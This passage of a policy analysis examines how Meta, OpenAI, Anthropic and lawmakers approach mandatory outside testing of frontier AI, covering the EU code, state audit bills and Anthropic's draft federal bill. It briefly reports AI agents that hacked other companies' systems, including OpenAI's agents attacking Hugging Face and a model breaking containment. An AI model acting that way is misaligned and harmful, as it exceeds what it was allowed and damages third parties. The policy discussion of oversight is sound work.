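If Meta brings a new model with systemic risk to the EU market, it could submit its own test results and argue that Article 55 requires nothing more. A signatory would have to hire evaluators or justify an exemption. The AI Office could accept Meta's results, demand further information, or evaluate the model itself with experts the Commission chooses. The office can also evaluate signatories' models, but it has less reason to do so when a developer has already supplied outside reports. By not signing, Meta avoids a commitment to hire evaluators of its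 own choice but runs a somewhat higher risk that the Commission will appoint them instead.

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, so the model would not qualify for the EU AI Act's transition period for older models if Meta offered it in the EU.

It is unclear how Meta has chosen to show compliance since its duties began. Meta was probably among the companies that answered the AI Office's information requests in 2026, but the Commission has not published the replies.

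### Zuckerberg's case against a fixed review

Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in the United States on 10 August 2026 in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that close collaboration between laboratories and government would be more productive than "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases". The essay appeared days after Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

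He proposed that laboratories lend the government technical staff and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This early warning would let agencies find and patch weaknesses in critical systems while the developer finished the model, so its public release would not be delayed.

His main reason was competition with China. He argued that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and a policy that delayed American releases by one month could put the country's lead at risk. Unlike Kaplan's argument, this is an objection to external testing itself, but only where a release has to wait for the test. It does not apply to a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, because no release has to wait for the audit.

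The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most outside tests, which is close to the month-long delay that worried Zuckerberg. A developer would lose all of that time if it sent its model to evaluators only after finishing everything else, but it might lose very little if they worked alongside its own testers.

Zuckerberg's own proposal would shorten the delay further, because outsiders could learn a lot from checkpoints before training ends. A law could require developers to share these checkpoints. The finished model would still need a final test, since later training can add abilities and developers often add safeguards late, but most of the testing would already be done.

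He also conceded that when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer. That is a good argument for a flexible timetable, but a statute could provide one by letting an agency shorten or extend a review case by case. The essay does not propose giving the government the power to require more time when a developer disagrees.

Meta itself delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. This is consistent with his warning about China, because a delay at one company sets the country back less than a rule that delays every laboratory. But the delay does show that Meta sometimes considers safety work worth a wait of several months.

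### Centralisation

Zuckerberg is more worried about concentrated power than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In the essay, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects that giving everyone powerful tools will help defenders repair more systems than attackers can break.

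If that is right, it is a much stronger reason to be wary of letting an authority block models than to avoid testing. An authority that decides which models the public may use has a great deal of control, while an evaluator who publishes findings doesn't gain control of the model and gives customers and rival developers information they can act on.

Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. The directors can check management, but they are not external testers. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far its board can resist him.

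His best point against release tests is that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A law that required tests only for released models would not cover those models, and could give laboratories a reason to hold a model back. The EU code's evaluator clause has this gap. But the obvious remedy is to test internal models too, which would mean more external testing than the code requires.

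Another possible objection, which Zuckerberg doesn't raise in the essay, is that developers would have to repeat similar tests in several countries. That would be a reason for governments to agree to accept each other's results, rather than to require no tests.

### Open models, before and after Muse

Meta argued in its 2024 letter on SB 1047 that liability would discourage developers from releasing open models. That argument did not apply to Muse Spark, whose weights Meta did not release. Even so, two months after the model's launch, Meta had not agreed to voluntary federal testing. The company said it was "working through the details", according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, so it was not refusing on principle.

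In August Meta returned to open weights. It released a model called Muse Glimmer and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove the hurdles facing American open models. He named restrictions on training data and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but did not mention safety tests.

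A binding test could still be harder on Meta than on its rivals. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so an evaluator has to judge an open model by what it can do without them. The same model might pass if it ran only on the developer's servers, behind filters and monitoring. An open developer would have reason to object if a law set the same pass mark for open and closed models, although the risks they pose also differ. A law that required only disclosure or an audit would not create this problem.

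Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open AI helps people defend themselves against hacking. He added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta has a commercial interest in rules that favour open models, although Lane's criticism does not refute the case for them.

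### Meta in Washington since July 2026

The clearest test of Meta's position was a proposal published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He called for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. White House officials wanted the new body to test advanced models before wide release. This would have given it a stronger role than FINRA, which does little to vet investment products before they go on sale.

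Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg said he opposed the proposed AI watchdog, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course but urged him to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*.

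Politico's two anonymous sources gave different accounts. If the official is right, Meta's opposition extends beyond government reviewers, because industry would have run both of the regulators then under consideration, as Constantin reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement in the essay that an industry-wide version of Meta's board process would be helpful. The second account fits the essay better, since a lenient regulator need not set rigid deadlines.

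Meta's position on the FRONTIER Act is even less clear. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, two members of the House introduced it on 23 July, and it would license private organisations to verify that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. OpenAI backs the bill. Zuckerberg's essay, published 18 days after the bill was introduced, does not mention it.

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for the industry to pace its progress together. He called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that Meta's AI division already used them in several areas (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also wanted there to be a larger and more diverse group of evaluators.

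Two weeks later he signed the accord. Meta and the other signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The committee's role resembles the one Zuckerberg gave Meta's board in his August essay, which did not mention an outside auditor. Meta's promises became more specific in the autumn, but its view of legal requirements changed much less. The accord does allow that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

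### Harms that a company cannot reverse

Zuckerberg's approach works best when people can see a problem and fix it, and biology is the hardest case for it. He wrote that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades and have rarely become a significant issue, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. By then, it could be too late for the developer of an open model to withdraw it. The comparison with lawyers also fits biology poorly, because two sides in court can use equally good lawyers at the same time, but a new pathogen could spread for months while defenders develop and distribute a vaccine.

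Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical production of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Both measures would help, even against an attacker who used no AI, but neither is a reason to release a model before finding out what it can do. His plan to share checkpoints suggests that he sees the value of finding out early.

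The remaining dispute is whether a developer should be free to refuse a test or ignore its result. Zuckerberg relies on liability and on customers, who he thinks won't use agents they can't trust. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

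Voluntary safety work also depends on what managers choose to fund. A critic of the essay wrote in Tech Policy Press that Zuckerberg's 2023 plan for a "Year of Efficiency" included raising the proportion of engineers and never mentioned responsibility or ethics. A company can cut its own evaluation programme in a plan like this, but it could drop a test required by law only if the law changed.

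## State audit bills, 2025 and 2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly audit, bills in California and New York proposed audits again in 2025, but both states removed the requirement before the bills became law. Illinois kept the requirement in its 2026 bill. The Massachusetts Senate has since voted to go further and require outside evaluation of the models themselves several times a year. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois and go no further.

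### The audits that California and New York dropped

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. A July version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The legislature removed the clause shortly before passing the bill in September, leaving only a duty to disclose any use of outside assessors.

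Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after the bill had lost its audit requirement. It said the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models. It did not make its support depend on restoring the audit requirement, so the endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted mandatory disclosure but little evidence of its position on mandatory external testing.

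An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 does not. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed law. It is unclear whether any of the six developers asked for the audit requirement to be removed in either state.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom on 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, but did not name the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI. It argued that a company shouldn't have to prove the same thing several times under slightly different rules.

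Under its own proposal, OpenAI would have met California's requirements without doing anything new, because it already had an agreement with the federal institute and had said it would sign the EU code. The code's evaluator clause goes further than the audit in SB 53 would have, but a developer can withdraw from a federal agreement. Since either would have been enough, a developer could have satisfied the state law through a non-binding agreement.

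California accepted a much narrower version of the idea. SB 53 lets a developer meet its requirements for reporting safety incidents by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. The option does not cover the rest of the law, and signing the EU code does not qualify a developer for it.

### Illinois keeps the audit

SB 315 became public on 13 May 2026 and passed the Illinois Senate eight days later, 52 to 5. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill was functionally the same as the California and New York laws, except that it added third-party audits. Ziosi describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois frameworks.

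OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the Illinois bill. OpenAI said it would help create a national standard for the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the requirements mirrored what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, according to SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*. He valued the law because it set a baseline for every leading developer. If he is right, the law would change little about what Anthropic already does, but the company would no longer be free to stop.

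The audit was the most disputed part of the bill in committee. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called it an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would not bind the firms he described unless a later law lowered the threshold. Kudon and other advocates also worried, with more reason, that a state adding its own provisions would upset the national standard that companies wanted. Illinois was adding a provision that California and New York had left out.

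Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, objected that companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". The gap he describes is real, because the statute requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and hardly any exist for frontier AI. But auditors are unlikely to develop standards before companies have to hire them, and Illinois has allowed until 2028.

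Google is a member of Chamber of Progress, according to SoylentNews. Membership is weak evidence of Google's own view, because a trade group can oppose a bill without every member's agreement. The positions of Meta, Microsoft and xAI on SB 315 are unclear.

Two California bills addressed the shortage of qualified auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Fathom, the non-profit that now supports the FRONTIER Act, promoted the bill. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor. It is unclear whether either became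 law by the governor's signing deadline at the end of September 2026, or what the six developers thought of them.

### Two ways to get a national standard

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said after the Illinois vote that the company was pushing for similar laws in other states. The strategy makes sense for a company that wants a single federal rule and cannot get one. If enough large states pass the same law, developers have one set of duties to meet, and Congress has a text it can adopt. The disadvantage is that states would then be under pressure not to go beyond that law, even if one of them discovered in 2029, for example, that the Illinois audits were missing serious problems.

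Anthropic has supported stronger requirements as states proposed them, first disclosure in California, then a compliance audit in Illinois, and then outside evaluation in Massachusetts. A developer that offers the same model nationwide can hardly run a separate safety programme for each state, so in practice the strictest state's law tends to apply everywhere. This gives a single legislature a great deal of influence over a national industry. Developers could also face overlapping or even conflicting duties.

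The sponsors of these bills would have preferred Congress to act. Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that states "shouldn't be doing this". Senator Barry Finegold of Massachusetts said much the same at an event in Boston in September, and added that states would keep acting until there was a federal law (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

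### What the Massachusetts Senate passed

The Massachusetts proposal is one chapter of a 337-page economic development bill. The Senate's budget committee reported a version on 16 July 2026, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), that required developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators had been involved. A week later Senator Rush offered an amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which added a yearly compliance audit and a separate independent evaluation. The Senate passed the whole bill on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

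The audit closely follows the one in Illinois. The evaluation has no equivalent in any state law. Under the text published by the Massachusetts Legislature, it would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a risk report at least every 180 days. The report covers the models it has released and any model it uses internally that is materially more capable.
2. Within 30 days of each report, the developer engages at least one outside evaluator. In any case it must have an evaluation done at least once every 120 days.
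3. The evaluator gets the unredacted documents and access to the developer's most capable models, and can put questions to the developer, which must give reasonable answers.
4. The evaluator makes its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, and of how far the models could automate AI research. It also says whether it disagrees with the developer's report and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.
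5. Within 30 days of delivering its findings, the evaluator publishes them, with redactions only on grounds such as trade secrets and security.

This is grade 4 (independent evaluation with public findings) on the scale used earlier. Unlike the EU code's evaluator clause, it also covers powerful models that a developer uses only internally.

The proposal also has weaknesses. It gives the evaluator a right of access to the models but does not expressly require the evaluator to run tests, and it sets no minimum time for testing. The developer can impose the same security restrictions as in Illinois. It also chooses the evaluator and pays for the evaluation unless the state finds other funding. An evaluator must certify to the attorney general that it does not depend financially on the developer, which will be difficult for a small firm whose main customers are a few AI companies.

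Oddly, the Senate text does not list failure to commission an evaluation among the violations that can lead to a fine, though it lists others, including failure to publish a required document and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The text also requires developers to link to the evaluator's report on their websites. The attorney general might therefore still be able to fine a developer that skipped the evaluation, since it would have no report to link to, but a court could disagree.

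### Four months or six

Accounts of the bill give different intervals for the evaluations because legislators wrote two versions. The four-month figure is the 120 days in the text the Senate passed. The six-month figure matches *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which Representative Cusack of Braintree offered in the Massachusetts House. The Senate bill's 180-day interval for risk reports adds to the confusion because it is also about six months.

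| | Bill passed by the Senate | House amendment 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Every 120 days | Every 180 days |
| Compliance audit | Yearly | Yearly |
| Earliest start for both | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in revenue from AI, or over $1 billion spent on AI research in a year |
| Automation of AI research | Evaluator must assess it | Not mentioned in the evaluation clause |
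| Evaluators taking jobs with the developer | No waiting period | One-year ban |
| Fine for skipping an evaluation | Not listed expressly | Up to $1 million |

The House schedule is tidier because reports and evaluations both come every 180 days, so each evaluator has a new report to review. The Senate's schedule requires two reports and three evaluations a year, so if a developer reported only as often as required, one evaluator would review a report that another had already assessed. The developer could avoid this by reporting every 120 days.

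The difference between the coverage tests would matter most for a new laboratory with little revenue. If such a laboratory spent $2 billion a year on research and trained a model above the computing threshold, the House amendment would cover it but the Senate bill would not.

It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Ryan (2026) wrote in August, in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, that House members still had to agree to the Senate's provision, which suggests that the House had not passed its own equivalent.

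### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Ryan reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America, explained the endorsement at the Boston event, which the company had sponsored. He said an independent evaluator needed to verify a company's claim that its technology was safe, and that the government needed "the power to step in and do something about it".

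Under the bill, Massachusetts could not use an evaluator's findings to halt a model's development, and the fines are for missing documents, false statements and broken promises, not for dangerous models. If an evaluator reported that a model posed a serious risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, the developer could lawfully keep selling it. Publication of that finding would still put the developer under heavy pressure from customers, insurers and other governments.

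Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. His comparison overstates what the Illinois audit requires, because a car inspector has to look at the car, while an Illinois auditor can do the job by reading the developer's records.

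He is right that the evaluations would be much more work. If all six developers qualified, evaluators would have to complete about 18 evaluations a year on the Senate's schedule and 12 on the House's, each covering several kinds of catastrophe. Few organisations can do this well. Both versions require the attorney general to publish qualification standards and help new evaluators get started, but they allow a year for that plan, and the first evaluations could be due sooner. A longer interval at the start would reduce the risk of hurried, superficial reports.

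OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. But the Senate text does not require a release to wait for an evaluation. A developer whose last evaluation took place on 1 March could release a new model on 10 March, and the next evaluation would not be due until 29 June. Any delay would be indirect, for instance if engineers preparing a launch had to answer an evaluator's questions. A critic who wanted stricter rules could object that, in this example, the public would have the model for more than three months before an outsider assessed it.

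Fowler's remaining argument was that inconsistent state laws don't make anyone safer and "just" mean "confusion". But the Senate bill uses the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic harm as Illinois, and nearly the same audit, so it would add to developers' duties without contradicting them. OpenAI had also accepted a departure from uniformity two months earlier, when Illinois added audits to a law modelled on California's. OpenAI probably does prefer uniform laws, but that doesn't explain why Illinois should be the last state to add something. More likely, OpenAI will accept a state-required yearly check on its compliance but not frequent outside judgements of its models. That is less than Altman asked for in 2023, when he wanted independent experts to judge the models themselves.

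Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, which describes the four-month version of the bill. Google's reasons are not publicly known. It may share OpenAI's concerns about speed and uniformity, or object to something else, such as the access evaluators would get. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no clear public position on the bill.

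Critics in Massachusetts argue that the rules would raise costs and make the state less attractive to AI companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*. But the bill's definition of a large developer depends on computing power and revenue, not location, so a laboratory would gain little by moving to New Hampshire if it still served customers in Boston.

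### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The bill is not law. According to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), six legislators from the two chambers are negotiating a joint version, and as of 16 November 2026 there was no public sign of how the talks were going. Boston 25 News says the negotiations began in September, but NEPM gives 31 July as the deadline for sending bills to such committees, so the earlier date is more likely. The negotiators could keep the Senate's evaluations, lengthen the interval between them, reduce the chapter to an Illinois-style audit or drop the chapter entirely. Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree, and her original economic development proposal contained no AI safeguards.

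The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing audit duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House has also intervened directly against a state bill. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

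Massachusetts legislators have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text and vote on it. If they keep the Senate's dates, the bill's audit and evaluation duties would begin on 1 January, four days before that deadline.

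## Anthropic's proposals for mandatory testing and their limits

Anthropic supports outside evaluations in Massachusetts that closely resemble those it proposed nationally in June 2026. Its requests to Congress have varied in strength. It asked only for disclosure in 2025, proposed independent evaluation in June 2026, and by October was circulating a draft bill that critics considered weaker than its June proposal. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined the strictest rules Anthropic has yet proposed.

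### From outside testing to disclosure

Anthropic predicted in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement for releasing AI models widely. Anthropic wrote that its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was not enough because the policy left decisions to a single private company.

Anthropic suggested testing in two stages. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen, designed to err toward false alarms rather than missed dangers. If the screen found a possible problem, experts would probably test the model more thoroughly. Private firms, universities and governments could all run tests, and government agencies would handle some tests for national security risks.

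Anthropic wanted practice runs before any such law, and legal mandates only for a small set of tests where companies had poor incentives to police themselves. It argued that nobody yet knew which standards to apply and that regulations are hard to remove once passed. It also argued that tests that were easy to run but measured safety badly would achieve nothing, while accurate but expensive ones would favour the richest companies. Eight months earlier Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory tests, so Anthropic had postponed the legal requirement but still expected one.

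In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would not have required outside testing. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and, for each model, a system card summarising the model's tests and their results. They would also have to protect whistleblowers. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the law would cover companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital.

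Anthropic's main reason was that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). Anthropic added in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures, and that the disclosures could show policymakers whether they needed to regulate further. Anthropic repeated the request that December, after California had passed its own disclosure law.

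The point about outdated methods is a good argument against a statute that lists particular tests, but a poor one against a statute that makes developers hire an outsider and lets the outsider choose the tests, which is roughly what Anthropic proposed a year later. Anthropic gave only policy reasons, but politics may also have played a part. Amodei was publicly fighting an attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws without replacing them, and a modest disclosure rule may have seemed the most that Congress would pass.

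### Why Anthropic returned to binding rules

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that governments should move beyond transparency to binding regulation, including mandatory third-party tests and the power to block dangerous models. His main example was Anthropic's own Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners. Amodei had earlier told Governor Newsom that prescriptive rules might start to make sense at around this time.

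He had expected best practices to be better established by then, but testing had not matured much. In the Advanced AI Framework, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that there was still no mature field of independent evaluators. It argued that waiting for a perfect policy would leave the public with no policy as the most severe risks approached. Anthropic's case for acting therefore depends much more on the growing danger of the models than on any improvement in the tests.

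### What the June framework requires

The framework covers a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the EU's, so it would cover many more models than the state laws do. The spending test would include a well-funded developer that had not yet sold much.

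The framework would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. In its 2024 post, Anthropic also wanted outside scrutiny of models' effects on elections and discrimination, but the framework leaves these out.

A developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also have to start "regularly" engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the same kind of access as in the Massachusetts bill, including to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models.

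The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, including any disagreement about the level of a risk. Evaluators could publish most things, including complaints about how the developer had treated them, but not trade secrets or national security information. A developer that failed to conduct a required evaluation would face fines that rose with its global revenue.

This is grade 4 on the scale used earlier, because the evaluator examines the models and makes its own assessment of each risk. But the framework sets no minimum testing time or passing score, and it does not require an outside test before each release. At release, the developer has to publish only its own system card, and only if the model is materially more capable than an earlier one in one of the risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards.

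A developer could publish a risk report in January, release a much stronger model in March and describe it in the next report in July. The public might not see an outsider's view of the model until August. An evaluator might look at it sooner, but the framework does not require that. Anyone who read only Amodei's call for mandatory third-party tests could easily have expected a stricter requirement.

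Anthropic anticipated "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick whichever evaluator asks the least of them. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay for evaluations through a common fund. These protections would be valuable, but the framework presents them as options for governments and does not make the evaluator requirement depend on them.

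### The routes to blocking a model

Anthropic did not recommend a single way to block dangerous models. It offered legislators a set of options, built around an agency that reviews the published documents and can act in any of these cases:

- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
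- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court, require it to treat equally capable models alike, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

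That last safeguard would give the evaluator a great deal of influence. If government scientists thought a model could help build a pathogen but the evaluator and the developer both disagreed, the agency could intervene only by showing that the evaluation was flawed. The ground concerning time and access would be especially useful here. An agency could hold up a company's next release because the last evaluator had been given only three days with the model. This is as close as the framework comes to requiring a proper outside test before a release.

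Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state laws unless it enacts federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic said, preemption should be narrow, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

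Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it.

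The draft turned several of the framework's optional safeguards for developers into requirements and left out some of its protections for the public.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Evaluators certify their independence; agencies could license, rate and assign them | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Risk that justifies blocking | Significant risk of catastrophe in any of four categories | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
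| Flawed or missing evaluation | Can justify a ban on further releases | Not reported as a ground for suspension |
| Who can block | An agency or a court, as legislators choose | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Preempted only by an equally strong federal law | Preempted on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The word "imminent" matters most, because an evaluator can find out whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen but can rarely know whether anyone is about to try. A judge might reasonably decide that a dangerous capability without a known plot is not an imminent risk, in which case the model would stay on the market. The framework would have let a finding of significant risk start the process, and it mentioned imminent risks mainly as a reason for courts to act faster.

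According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would also need to make its own detailed case at a hearing, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

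The preemption clause was Calvin's other main reason for thinking the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. As he understood it, state courts would lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, and the federal power replacing it would be very hard to use. The clause would also displace the Illinois audit law, which Anthropic had supported a few months earlier.

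Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued in a post quoted by thezvi that Anthropic's October draft was weaker than its June framework, so by the company's own standard it should not have preempted state law at all. The June framework had set conditions for preemption, and the draft did not meet them. This is the strongest of the objections because it doesn't depend on how much regulation a reader wants.

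Critics also attacked the amount of harm the draft required for an emergency suspension, which it took from the definition of catastrophic risk in state laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) noted that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the listed risks did not include fraud. In the state laws, the definition mostly determines which risks a company has to describe and manage. Using it as the minimum for suspending a model is much more restrictive.

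The Commerce Department could not have corrected these weaknesses later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Because the draft also displaced state laws, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

### Bullock's partial defence and Cimino's reply

Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder than most, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier laboratories had. He liked that evaluators would be engaged continuously and would get better access to information than under the rival FRONTIER Act. Hashim was much more critical overall but also praised the draft's security rules and its provisions on automated AI research.

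Bullock still considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. He suggested that someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

He considered the lack of licensing for evaluators inexcusable. He argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A careful developer might still hire a demanding evaluator, but the law also has to work for developers that are careless.

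Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He explained that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He then addressed four criticisms, as quoted by thezvi:

- **Preemption.** Anthropic would revise the clause to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.
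- **Blocking.** Courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but the standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
- **Thresholds.** The figures came from California law and did not remove companies' liability for smaller harms, though it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **The summer's incidents.** The draft already let a court halt internal use of a model and required developers to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Stricter reporting rules and measures against evaluator shopping would follow.

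Cimino conceded the most on preemption. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic called its own wording "not precise enough". That understates the problem, because the clause overrode state laws on outside evaluation altogether. On blocking, Cimino defended the principle of court approval, which was only one of the critics' complaints, and didn't say how he would change the test the judge has to apply.

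His answer on the summer's incidents was better. In thezvi's view, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have triggered none of the draft's provisions, because it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. If Cimino described the text correctly, OpenAI would at least have had to report the attack. But the harm was probably too small for a judge to suspend the agents, even though they had shown they could break into another company's systems.

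### The suspension of June 2026

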